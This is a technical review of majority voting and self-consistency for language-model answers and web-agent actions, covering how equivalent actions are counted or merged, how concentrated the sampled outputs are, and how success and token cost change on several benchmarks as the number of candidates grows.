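Voting looks less dependable where models are often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

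Both results can be true because the losses are mostly smaller than the gains. If a model is right 20% of the time and a wrong answer is the most common, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 20 points, but if the right answer is the most common at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. For a developer who cares about the total number of right answers, the relevant measure is the average, which improved slightly here. But that improvement depended on the choice of questions. On the 151 that Bahuguna had set aside for confirmation, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 31.8%.

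Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness on these questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's rate was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The correlation the Google team found on GSM8K may therefore not hold for harder material.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested directly whether errors scatter. The main comparison used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with its reasoning mode switched on and off, so that the model itself stayed the same. Each model answered every question eight times. If $n$ of its answers to a question are wrong and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide is

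$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, the wrong answers 12, 12, 12, 9 and 7 give $C = (3 \cdot 2)/(5 \cdot 4) = 0.3$. Reasoning raised average $C$ in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options in GPQA, $C$ would be about 0.33.

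Concentrated errors are harder to outvote, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, increasing the number of samples from one to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for non-reasoning models, but voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both groups.

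That last measure, the gain divided by the error rate before voting, makes it easier to compare old and new results. In the table below, the baseline before voting is a greedy answer for PaLM and Minerva and a single sample for the other models. Gemini's final answers were chosen by an arbiter rather than by counting votes.

| Model and benchmark | Samples | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Share of errors removed |
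|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | 40 | 56.5 | 74.4 | 41% |
| Minerva 62B, MATH | 256 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 15 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | Unlimited | 74.4 | 90.0 | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | Unlimited | 64.2 | 72.2 | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA Diamond | Unlimited | 72.0 | 73.2 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 4% |

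The share of errors that voting removes has no clear relation to the model's accuracy before voting. The type of question seems to matter more. Komiyama and colleagues tested six models on both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and for each model, voting removed a smaller share of the errors on GPQA (4% to 22%) than on AIME (21% to 61%). One likely reason is that GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers can't scatter over many values. Another is that GPQA tests specialist knowledge, and if a model has a fact wrong, all its samples may repeat the error. These results don't show which explanation is right.

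### What carries over to actions

The benefit of sampling more candidates should level off for actions as it does for answers, because every step has a most probable action, or a few that tie. The other conditions that made self-consistency work are less certain to hold for actions.

A maths problem has one right answer, whereas several actions may be useful at the same step and split the vote. Suppose a model proposes each of two useful actions 30% of the time and one useless action 40% of the time. A single candidate is useful 60% of the time, but a vote over many candidates almost always picks the useless action. This can happen even if the program groups equivalent actions perfectly, because the two useful actions are not equivalent.

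Errors may also be less spread out, because a web page usually offers only a few plausible links and buttons. Choosing one is more like answering a four-option question than a problem whose answer could be any number. More candidates could choose a link with a misleading label than the right one, just as Phi-4-reasoning gave the answer 60,671 more often than 237. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these experiments measured actions. If the result with short equations applies to agents, an agent's candidates may vary even less when it writes little reasoning before it acts.

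Finally, a wrong action can make an agent's later steps harder, unlike a wrong answer to a benchmark question, which doesn't affect the next question. An agent can easily undo some wrong actions, such as opening the wrong page, but may be unable to undo others, such as submitting an order. Accuracy on single answers doesn't show how often each kind will occur.

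## Deciding which actions count as the same vote

The result of a vote depends on the counting rule as well as on the candidates. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the price of a lamp that the shop doesn't sell. The right action is to exit and report that the lamp is unavailable, but the model words this in three ways. Ten candidates split as follows:

| Action | Votes |
|---|---|
| `exit("N/A")` | 2 |
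| `exit("Not found")` | 2 |
| `exit("No such lamp")` | 2 |
| `exit("$39.99")`, the price of a different lamp | 4 |

A program that compares the text exactly reports the wrong price, which has four votes, because the right action's six votes are split evenly among three wordings. If the program merges those wordings, it picks the right action.

The counting rule also changes what happens as N grows. If the model proposes these four actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the program breaks ties at random, step success is:

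| N | Exact matching | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.491 | 0.683 |
| 7 | 0.441 | 0.710 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

With the same samples, adding candidates lowers performance under one counting rule but raises it under the other. A developer whose agent gets worse with more candidates should check how the program counts votes before concluding that the model is more likely to generate wrong actions than right ones.

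Merging can also make a vote worse. Suppose the shop does sell the lamp for $39.99, but the model missed it in six of the ten candidates. Exact matching then picks the right price, and merging replaces it with a wrong answer. Like voting, merging helps only when the model tends to be right. Without merging, though, the count favours actions that can be written only one way, such as a scroll or `click(7)`, over searches and final answers, which the model can word in many ways.

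### Equivalent actions and alternative actions

Two actions are equivalent if they would have the same effect in every respect that matters to the task. Two actions can both be right without being equivalent. For example, an agent that needs to find a desk lamp could search for it or open the "Lighting" category, but these actions lead to different pages.

These alternatives also split the vote, but a program can't safely merge them without a way to check that both actions are right, and such a check would make the vote unnecessary. Merging can only repair splits between versions of the same action.

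An action's text doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In Lee and colleagues' action set, `search` enters text and submits it, while `type_text` only enters it. `search(15, "desk lamp")` and `type_text(15, "desk lamp")` enter the same text in the same element, but only the search loads a new page. Conversely, clicking a shop's logo often opens the same page as clicking its "Home" link, although the two elements have different numbers.

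### Scoring candidates instead of counting them

Exact matching works badly when the model can write the same action in many ways. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem on Bash, a command language for Linux and similar systems. In Bash, `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` do the same thing, but exact matching counts them separately. With five samples per task, exact matching produced no single majority command on 86% of the tasks. Going from 5 samples to 20 raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. When every sampled command is different, each gets one vote and the tie is broken at random, which is equivalent to sampling only once.

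Their alternative, Soft Self-Consistency, gives each candidate a score based on how probable the model found it, so a candidate can win without any duplicates. It works like this:

1. The program samples N candidates as usual.
2. For a candidate with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, it looks up the probability $q_i = P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$ that the model gave to each token, where $x$ is the prompt.
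3. It combines these probabilities into one score, using their mean, their minimum or their length-normalised product:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i, \qquad \min_i q_i, \qquad \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

4. It executes the candidate with the highest score.

The three formulas can rank candidates differently. A candidate with token probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.77, a minimum of 0.5 and a normalised product of 0.74. A candidate with 0.7 for all three tokens scores 0.7 on every formula, so it ranks above the first candidate only when the minimum is used. Wang and colleagues used separate development tasks to choose a formula for each benchmark, and a poor choice could do worse than exact-match voting. On the Bash development tasks, the minimum scored 18%, compared with 20% for exact-match voting and 24% for the mean.

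The main tests used CodeLlama-34B, a 2023 model from Meta, on three benchmarks: 150 Bash tasks, 50 requests in a simulated online shop called WebShop, and 134 household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. A dash means that a combination has no printed figure.

| Method | N | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
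| Exact-match vote | 5 | 28.0 | – | – |
| Exact-match vote | 10 | 28.7 | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| Soft Self-Consistency | 5 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 22.7 |
| Soft Self-Consistency | 10 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 |

Wang and colleagues call the single answer greedy, but they list a temperature of 0.7 for it, which would make it one random sample.

On Bash, the two methods score almost the same at N = 5, even though exact matching rarely produced a majority. At N = 10 they differ by 1.3 points, or about two tasks, which is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of two to three points. Votes split very often on these tasks, but scoring the candidates recovered little, possibly because many of the competing commands were different mistakes rather than different spellings of a right answer.

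The gain on WebShop is larger, but some of it may come from comparing several choices of colour, size and other options, which the exact-match method never did. That method voted on which product to buy, then used a single further run to choose the options, and this run often kept the defaults. Soft Self-Consistency scored complete purchases, including the options. When asked for natural-looking hair extensions, the exact-match method bought the right product in the default pink, while Soft Self-Consistency bought it in brown.

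ALFWorld is the closest of the three benchmarks to step voting because it is the only one where the agent selected an action at every step. At N = 10, Soft Self-Consistency had a success rate 4.7 points higher than exact matching, a difference of about six tasks. The standard deviations are about three points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The score doesn't depend on how many candidates agree, so an action that appears in nine of ten candidates can lose to the action in the tenth if the tenth's tokens are more probable. For agents that reason before acting, the score may also carry little information, because the reasoning often determines the action and makes its tokens highly probable whether it is right or wrong.

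Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues had a small open model score GPT-4's candidates. This beat voting by up to 4 points on WebShop, a difference of two tasks. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked less well, scoring 27.6% on Bash with ten samples, below exact-match voting.

Token probabilities helped little in a test on a newer web agent. Lee and colleagues tried DeepConf, which uses these probabilities to discard or down-weight votes from lower-confidence samples. With ten candidates per step on WebArena-Lite, the agent completed 43.8% of tasks using the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% using plain vote counting, a difference of one task in 165.

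### Merging with a language model

Lee and colleagues' own agent merges equivalent candidates before counting votes. Ordinary code first groups the candidates by action type and by the number of the element they target. This is enough for clicks, because two clicks on element 7 are identical. Only typing, searching and exiting with a message involve free text, so the program sends each group of those actions to a language model.

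The prompt allows the model to merge texts that differ in case, spacing or punctuation, or by a minor paraphrase or synonym. The model must not merge texts with different intents, and the prompt's example is the queries "apple store" and "apple id login". If the model is unsure, it should leave the candidates separate. It also picks one candidate to represent each group. That choice can matter because a shop's search engine may return different products for two queries that mean the same thing.

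Lee and colleagues tested the effect of merging on 341 tasks from GoBrowse, a collection of relatively short web tasks. A language model judged whether each run had succeeded.

| N | Success without merging | Success with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| 32 | 80.1% | not run |

Without merging, success fell by 3.2 points, or about 11 tasks, between N = 1 and N = 32. With merging, it rose slightly at N = 8 but was below the single-candidate level at N = 16.

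These figures don't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that merging restores the expected benefit of extra votes. With N held fixed, merging gained 1.2 points at N = 8 (about four tasks) and 0.3 points at N = 16 (about one task). They report a larger improvement at N = 8, from 80.1% to 84.5%, but 80.1% is the result for N = 32. They also cite a rise from 84.8% to 94.9% on the collection's Reddit tasks, but that compares one candidate with eight, with merging used for both, so it doesn't isolate the effect of merging. On the shop-administration tasks, success with merging fell from 82.7% at N = 1 to 74.7% at N = 16.

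Differences between experiments were larger than any of these effects. In a separate set of three runs on GoBrowse, the single-candidate agent averaged 86.9%, 3.6 points above the 83.3% in the table. Merging can't explain that gap, because an agent with N = 1 has nothing to merge. In a version of the agent that votes on plans as well as actions, merging added 1.1 points in one configuration and nothing in another.

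Merging is still worth doing, because counting two wordings of the same answer as different answers is plainly an error. But the ablation gives little reason to expect it to turn a falling curve into a rising one. Lee and colleagues also suggest that vote splitting likely caused the decline on Online-Mind2Web, although they merged candidates there too. The cautious prompt may leave some equivalent actions separate, and merging can't help at steps where the model most often proposes a wrong action.

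### Clicks on a screen

Agents that work from screenshots usually give a click as a pair of coordinates. Clicks at (412, 1088) and (415, 1090) probably hit the same button, but exact text matching counts them as different actions, so nearly every click could end up with only one vote.

One solution is to divide the screenshot into a grid. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing among an agent's candidates, uses 100 × 100 cells and merges two candidates if they have the same action type, their points fall in the same cell, and any text or scroll direction matches. On a screen of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a cell is about 19 pixels wide and 11 high. The rule is quick to apply, but the cell borders are arbitrary. Clicks at horizontal positions 18 and 21 land in different cells although they are three pixels apart, and clicks on two adjacent buttons can share a cell.

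Region voting avoids the fixed borders. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) expands each click into a 50 × 50 pixel square centred on it. The program counts how many squares cover each pixel, finds the areas with the highest count, and selects the largest. Two clicks support each other if they are less than 50 pixels apart both horizontally and vertically. If the model outputs a box around its target instead of a point, the program uses that box in place of the square.

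A square that is too small splits votes for the same large button, and one that is too large combines votes for neighbouring buttons. When Du and colleagues increased the size, accuracy rose at first and then fell. Their best size may not suit another screen, because 50 pixels covers a much smaller part of the interface on a high-resolution display.

Du and colleagues used region voting only to locate a target on the screen. Fan and colleagues adapted it to complete actions by pooling clicks by region and matching everything else exactly. The program then executes the sampled click nearest the centre of the winning region. With the same nine candidates per step, average step success was 0.2 to 2.8 points higher with region counting than with grid counting, depending on the model.

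Pooling clicks corrects small errors in aiming at the right target, but it can't help when most clicks are on the wrong one. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight clicks per instruction and selected the one with the smallest total distance to the others. This changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points relative to the greedy click, even though coverage was 5.1 to 11.0 points above greedy accuracy. When the greedy click missed and at least one sample hit, the right location often appeared only once or twice among the eight. A rule that favours the largest cluster will usually reject such a click, even with a better measure of distance.

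A program with access to the page's structure can avoid most of these problems by looking up which element lies under each point and counting votes for elements instead of coordinates.

### Choosing a counting rule

Each way of counting suits some kinds of action and carries its own risk:

| Rule | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Scrolls, menu choices and clicks on numbered elements | Splits votes between versions of one action |
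| Normalisation, meaning fixed rules for case, spacing or the order of options | Search queries and structured tool calls | Misses paraphrases, and merges texts where case or order matters |
| Grid cells or regions | Clicks given as coordinates | Splits clicks on one large button or pools clicks on neighbouring ones |
| Merging model or similarity threshold | Free-text queries and answers | Merges actions that look alike but differ in effect |
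| Continuous score | Commands with many valid forms | Ignores agreement, so a single confident mistake can win |

An agent can combine these rules. The safest order is to separate candidates by action type and target, then normalise what is left, and use a merging model only for free text.

Normalisation rules have to fit the field they apply to. Ignoring capital letters is harmless in most search boxes but wrong for passwords and Bash options. For example, `ls -r` lists files in reverse order, while `ls -R` includes the contents of subfolders.

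No set of rules can determine in every case whether two shell commands achieve the same task. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), a report on a contest to translate English into Bash, notes that this problem is undecidable and gives the example of `tree`, `ls -R` and `find -print`, which can all list the files in a folder and its subfolders. A practical test is to run both commands in an isolated copy of the system and compare the outputs. However, two commands can print the same output and still change different files, and such side effects are hard to compare.

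A language model can judge whether two commands are equivalent when rules can't match them, but the wording of the question matters. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) gives a model a task, a reference command and a second command, and asks whether the second command accomplishes the task. One version of the prompt also includes both commands' outputs. That question suits grading, where a correct command is available. A vote has no such reference, so the question would lead the model to merge different actions that both seem right. When merging votes, the question should be whether the two commands would have the same effect.

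Similarity thresholds take less computation but account even less for what actions do. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups outputs whose embeddings are similar enough. A language model then picks the best output from the largest group. This is risky because a small change in text can make a large change in effect. For example, `find tmp -mtime +7 -print` lists the files in a folder that are more than a week old, but replacing `-print` with `-delete` deletes them.

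Suppose three of ten candidates propose the listing `find` command, three propose the deleting one, and four propose `ls -l tmp`, which only shows the folder's contents. With exact matching, the program runs `ls -l tmp`. If the program merges the two `find` commands, they win six votes to four, and it may delete the files even though seven of the ten candidates did not propose deleting them.

Exact matching can make the right action lose by counting equivalent versions of it separately, but it never executes an action when another exact version had more votes. Wrongly merging different actions can, as in the deletion example, so Lee and colleagues' instruction to keep uncertain cases apart is a sensible default. For payments, deletions and messages, the program should require an exact match on every detail that affects the outcome, such as the amount or the recipient. Within a merged group,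 it can execute the most common exact version instead of an arbitrary one.

Developers who have saved the raw candidates can compare counting rules without sampling again. They can recount the votes at each logged step under two rules and look only at the steps where the winner changes. If there are very few, a more elaborate rule is unlikely to affect task success. If there are many, reading a sample of them will show whether the program is grouping versions of the same action or mistakenly counting different actions as the same.

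## Why extra samples repeat the leading action

When a program groups equivalent actions correctly, almost all the candidates at a step often turn out to be the same action. An extra candidate can affect the vote by introducing a new action or by changing the balance between actions that already have votes. When one action is much more likely than the others, extra candidates seldom do either.

### How many different actions appear

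If the model proposes action $a$ with probability $p_a$, the chance that none of N independent candidates proposes it is $(1-p_a)^N$. Adding up each action's chance of appearing at least once gives the expected number of distinct actions:

$$D_N = \sum_a \left[1-(1-p_a)^N\right].$$

The table compares a concentrated step, where three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, with a spread step, where four actions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

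| N | Distinct actions, concentrated | Chance the next candidate is new | Distinct actions, spread | Chance the next candidate is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 18% | 1.0 | 70% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 7% | 2.8 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6% | 3.5 | 7% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3% | 3.9 | 1% |

At the concentrated step, going from 10 candidates to 20 adds 0.44 new actions on average, or one for every 23 extra model calls. A new action typically gets one or two votes, while the leading action gets about 18. The new actions can increase coverage, but they don't change which action wins the vote.

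A lopsided vote is also very hard to reverse. Suppose the model has two possible actions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first ten candidates split nine to one. Ten more candidates would have to split at least nine to one the other way just to produce a tie. The chance of that is

$$10\,(0.1)^9(0.9) + (0.1)^{10} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about 9 in a billion. A developer doesn't know the true probabilities, and a nine-to-one vote can come from a less lopsided distribution. But even if the model proposed the leading action only 60% of the time, the chance of a tie or a reversal would be about 1 in 600. After a six-to-four vote from that same distribution, it would be 17%.

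### Vote share, entropy and margin

Three numbers summarise how much the candidates agree: the top vote share, the margin between the two highest vote shares, and the entropy, which measures how widely the votes are spread over all the actions. With $p_t(a)$ again standing for the vote share of action $a$ at step $t$, the margin and the entropy are:

$$\Delta_t = p_t(a^{(1)}) - p_t(a^{(2)}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a)\,\ln p_t(a).$$

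For a nine-to-one vote, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. The maximum entropy for $k$ different actions is $\ln k$, which grows with $k$, so researchers often divide the entropy by $\ln k$ to normalise it. The nine-to-one vote has two different actions, so its normalised entropy is $0.325/\ln 2 = 0.325/0.693 = 0.47$.

| Votes | Top vote share | Margin | Entropy | Entropy / ln k |
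|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.92 |

Entropy and margin can rank votes differently. When the leading action has six of ten votes, a single rival with four votes is much closer to overtaking it than any of four rivals with one vote each. The vote split among four rivals has higher entropy, even though its leading action is safer. The margin is therefore a better guide to whether more candidates could change the decision.

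All three numbers come from a small sample, and the top vote share tends to be higher than the model's actual probability of proposing that action. If the model is equally likely to propose either of two actions, the top vote share among ten candidates still averages 0.62, and the margin averages 0.25. Even a unanimous vote can come from a model that sometimes proposes other actions. If the model proposes the leading action with probability 0.9, all ten candidates agree 35% of the time.

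### How often web-agent votes are lopsided

Lee and colleagues recorded the votes at every step of their WebArena-Lite runs with ten candidates. The winning action's share of the vote averaged 0.762 and was above 0.9 at about 42% of steps. All ten candidates agreed (zero entropy) at about 40% of steps, while normalised entropy was above 0.6 at about 49%.

The 42% and the 40% describe almost the same steps, since with ten votes a share above 0.9 must be 1.0. The 49% is the share of steps with high normalised entropy. The paper doesn't define its normalisation, but its averages fit division by $\ln k$, while division by $\ln 10$ would imply a much lower average vote share. On the $\ln k$ scale, an eight-to-two vote scores 0.72 and counts as high entropy, although ten more candidates would almost never reverse it. So some of these steps are much less open than the label suggests. As a group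 they are still contested, because the other figures imply that the winning action averaged only a little over half of the votes.

Unanimous votes account for much of the waste. At the 40% of steps where all ten candidates agreed, nine of them repeated the first, and these repeats made up 36% of all the candidates the agent sampled. Doubling N doubles the number of candidates sampled at such steps but very rarely changes the action.

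Repetition doesn't explain why success stayed flat between ten and twenty candidates on the contested half of the steps, where extra votes can change the winner. Those changes may have hurt as often as they helped, as in the earlier mixture of contested and misleading steps. Repetition also can't explain the fall in success on Online-Mind2Web, because duplicate votes add expense without making the chosen action worse.

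### Where the repetition comes from

On some pages, only one action makes sense. If a cookie notice covers the page, for example, the agent may need to close it before doing anything else, and a developer should hope for ten identical candidates. When candidates do differ, much of the variation is in the details of the action. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tool-use tasks. Consistency averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools but only 0.69 for the arguments, the values the agent passes to a tool. Merging arguments that differ only in wording removes that variation.

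Most of the variety between candidates comes from the reasoning before the action. *State-OPD* (2026), a paper on a method for training small agents, tested this with Qwen3-4B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, sampling 16 responses at temperature 1.0 at each of 1,615 steps. When the model wrote new reasoning each time, all the valid responses gave the same action at 44.3% of steps. When the model reused one piece of reasoning and resampled only the action, that figure rose to 88.5%. An agent that reasons once and then samples ten actions therefore gets little more information than it would from one sample.

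Even when each sample reasons afresh, all of them start from the same context, including any mistaken reasoning from earlier steps. In another experiment, *State-OPD* had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, take over from Qwen3-4B partway through a task. Deleting the smaller model's reasoning, while keeping every action and observation, raised the larger model's success rate by 0.8 percentage points after early takeovers and by 20.3 points after late ones. The experiment involved no voting, but it suggests that earlier reasoning can mislead even a stronger model.

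The same dependence on context may help explain why agents get stuck. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) counted how often a ReAct agent using Llama-3.1-8B repeated an action in an unchanged situation in TextWorld, a set of text-based cooking games. It did so 656 times and reached a new situation within three steps in only 14 of those cases. If the model is that likely to repeat itself, sampling it ten times at such a step will mostly produce the failed action again.

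Low temperature adds to the repetition by concentrating probability on the top tokens. If a single token decides between two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. Near temperature zero, candidates are nearly identical, though small numerical differences can still make them diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of an agent using the model DeepSWE-preview and found that two runs typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero.

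### Training that narrows a model's outputs

A base model has only learned to predict text. Training it further to follow instructions and give useful answers makes its outputs more alike. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared base and further-trained versions of Llama models by their branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. The further training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, which fits the finding that an action varies little once the reasoning is written.

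Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward, often narrows a model's outputs further. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that outputs became steadily more alike in meaning and style during this training. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that, in mathematics and coding, the trained model commonly succeeds more often on a single attempt, but the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts stalls or falls. Sampling many candidates from such a model would find fewer alternatives than sampling from the original model.

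The most direct evidence on actions comes from *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a computer from screenshots. The paper sampled eight actions at each of 54 steps and converted their entropy into an effective number of actions, the number of equally likely actions that would give the same entropy.

| Model | Effective number of actions | Coverage over 8 runs |
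|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 2.43 | 22.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.85 | 26.7% |
| After training on successful runs found by search | 3.12 | 30.3% |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the model's choices, yet coverage went up. The other method tried up to three of the most common actions at a step in separate copies of the desktop and trained the model on the runs that succeeded, which widened its choices. So whether training narrows a model's choices depends on the method, and narrowing isn't always harmful. As *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out, entropy can fall because a model has stopped making errors or because it has lost correct strategies, and measuring total entropy doesn't distinguish the two.

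Other results on agents are mixed. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports that a research agent in training began repeating nearly identical searches while its reward stopped improving. But *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found that entropy repeatedly rose and fell during agent training instead of steadily falling, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training with tools raised both average accuracy and coverage. A developer can't assume a newer version of a model will produce less varied candidates, and should measure the votes again after switching.

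### Whether more variety produces better actions

Raising the temperature makes rare actions more common, but when a single token determines the action, it can't change which action leads, because the temperature formula preserves the order of the probabilities. In the example above, temperature 1.5 turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.64 and 0.36. A very large vote still picks the same action, but picking it reliably takes roughly twice as many candidates. When the model reasons first, temperature can alter the mix of arguments it produces, which may change the leading action for better or worse.

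For a single sampled action, higher temperatures mostly do harm. Gurjar and colleagues ran three open models on TextWorld at several temperatures, taking one action per step:

| Temperature | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Mistral Small 22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4 | 27.7 | 60.2 |
| 0.7 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 39.8 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 5.8 |

The figures are average scores as a percentage of the maximum. Higher temperatures produced more invalid or incoherent actions. A vote would discard some of these because they tend to differ from one another, so the loss under voting could be smaller. The models tested were also small and older, and newer ones may lose less at higher temperatures.

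Some of the new actions are useful if the agent can recognise them. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a second model assessed the candidate actions of an agent doing physical tasks. Performance rose from 52.6% at temperature zero to 60.0% at 1.25, then dropped sharply from 1.75 onwards. A majority vote would gain less from the same candidates, because it rejects a rare action whether it is good or bad.

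Asking the model directly for varied actions has a similar limitation. Gurjar and colleagues prompted the model for a list of 20 possible actions in one call, removed those the agent had already tried in the same situation, and chose among the rest using token probabilities. This scored between 44.6% and 73.6% on TextWorld, above every temperature setting for all three models. Choosing at random from the same lists did substantially worse than ordinary prompting, so the lists contained many poor actions. Counting votes wouldn't help, since each action normally appears on a list only once.

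Drawing candidates from different prompts can give a vote useful variety. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables using agents with different personas, and it cites earlier work that found varied prompts more useful than temperature alone. Varied prompts can change the leading action, which temperature can't do when the action is a single token. Suppose there is only one wrong action, and one prompt yields the right action with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.7. If the candidates are split evenly between the prompts, the average probability of the right action is 0.55, so a large vote chooses it. If the second probability were 0.5, the average would be 0.45 and the vote would still fail.

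Using different models can also add variety. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, four complete runs by GPT-4.1 had a coverage of 69.1% on GAIA. One run each by GPT-4.1 and three other models reached 74.6%, although each of the other three was less accurate on its own than GPT-4.1. Both figures measure coverage, though, and in a majority vote the weaker models could outvote the best one.

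### Agreement is not correctness

Agreement among samples provides some information, but even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Lee and colleagues found that successful runs had lower entropy and higher margins than failed ones.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors on factual questions. For each question, they generated one greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer of the other errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Voting may therefore be unable to correct a larger share of the errors that better models still make.

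Tan and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of the sampled answers could separate right answers from wrong ones. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46 when the model repeated the same error, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A different model was less likely to repeat the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

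These were factual answers, but *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents' whole runs can also be consistent and wrong on hard tasks. Training may also make agreement less trustworthy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that confidence matched accuracy less closely in models that had lost more entropy.

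## Testing how task success changes with the number of candidates

A developer has to run whole tasks at several values of N to find out whether extra candidates lead to better actions. Lee and colleagues did this on three sets of web tasks.

### Success and cost on three benchmarks

The tests varied only the number of candidates, N, and kept the same agent, model (gpt-oss-120b) and method of merging equivalent candidates. On WebArena-Lite, a program checked each result by looking for specific page states or database entries. On Online-Mind2Web and GoBrowse, a language model that can read screenshots judged whether the agent had succeeded. The WebArena-Lite and GoBrowse figures are averages of three runs, but computing costs limited Online-Mind2Web to one run per setting.

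The table gives task success and the number of tokens per task.

| N | WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) | GoBrowse (341 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8%, 96,000 | 22.6%, 169,000 | 86.9%, 47,000 |
| 5 | 42.4%, 460,000 | 20.2%, 888,000 | 87.8%, 249,000 |
| 10 | 43.2%, 920,000 | 17.9%, 1.7 million | 88.0%, 481,000 |
| 20 | 43.0%, 1.8 million | 15.1%, 3.6 million | 87.8%, 995,000 |

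Dividing the extra tokens per task by the change in success gives the price of each added percentage point:

| Increase in N | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | GoBrowse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 101,000 tokens per point | Success fell by 2.4 points | 224,000 tokens per point |
| 5 to 10 | 575,000 tokens per point | Success fell by 2.3 points | 1.2 million tokens per point |
| 10 to 20 | Success fell by 0.2 points | Success fell by 2.8 points | Success fell by 0.2 points |

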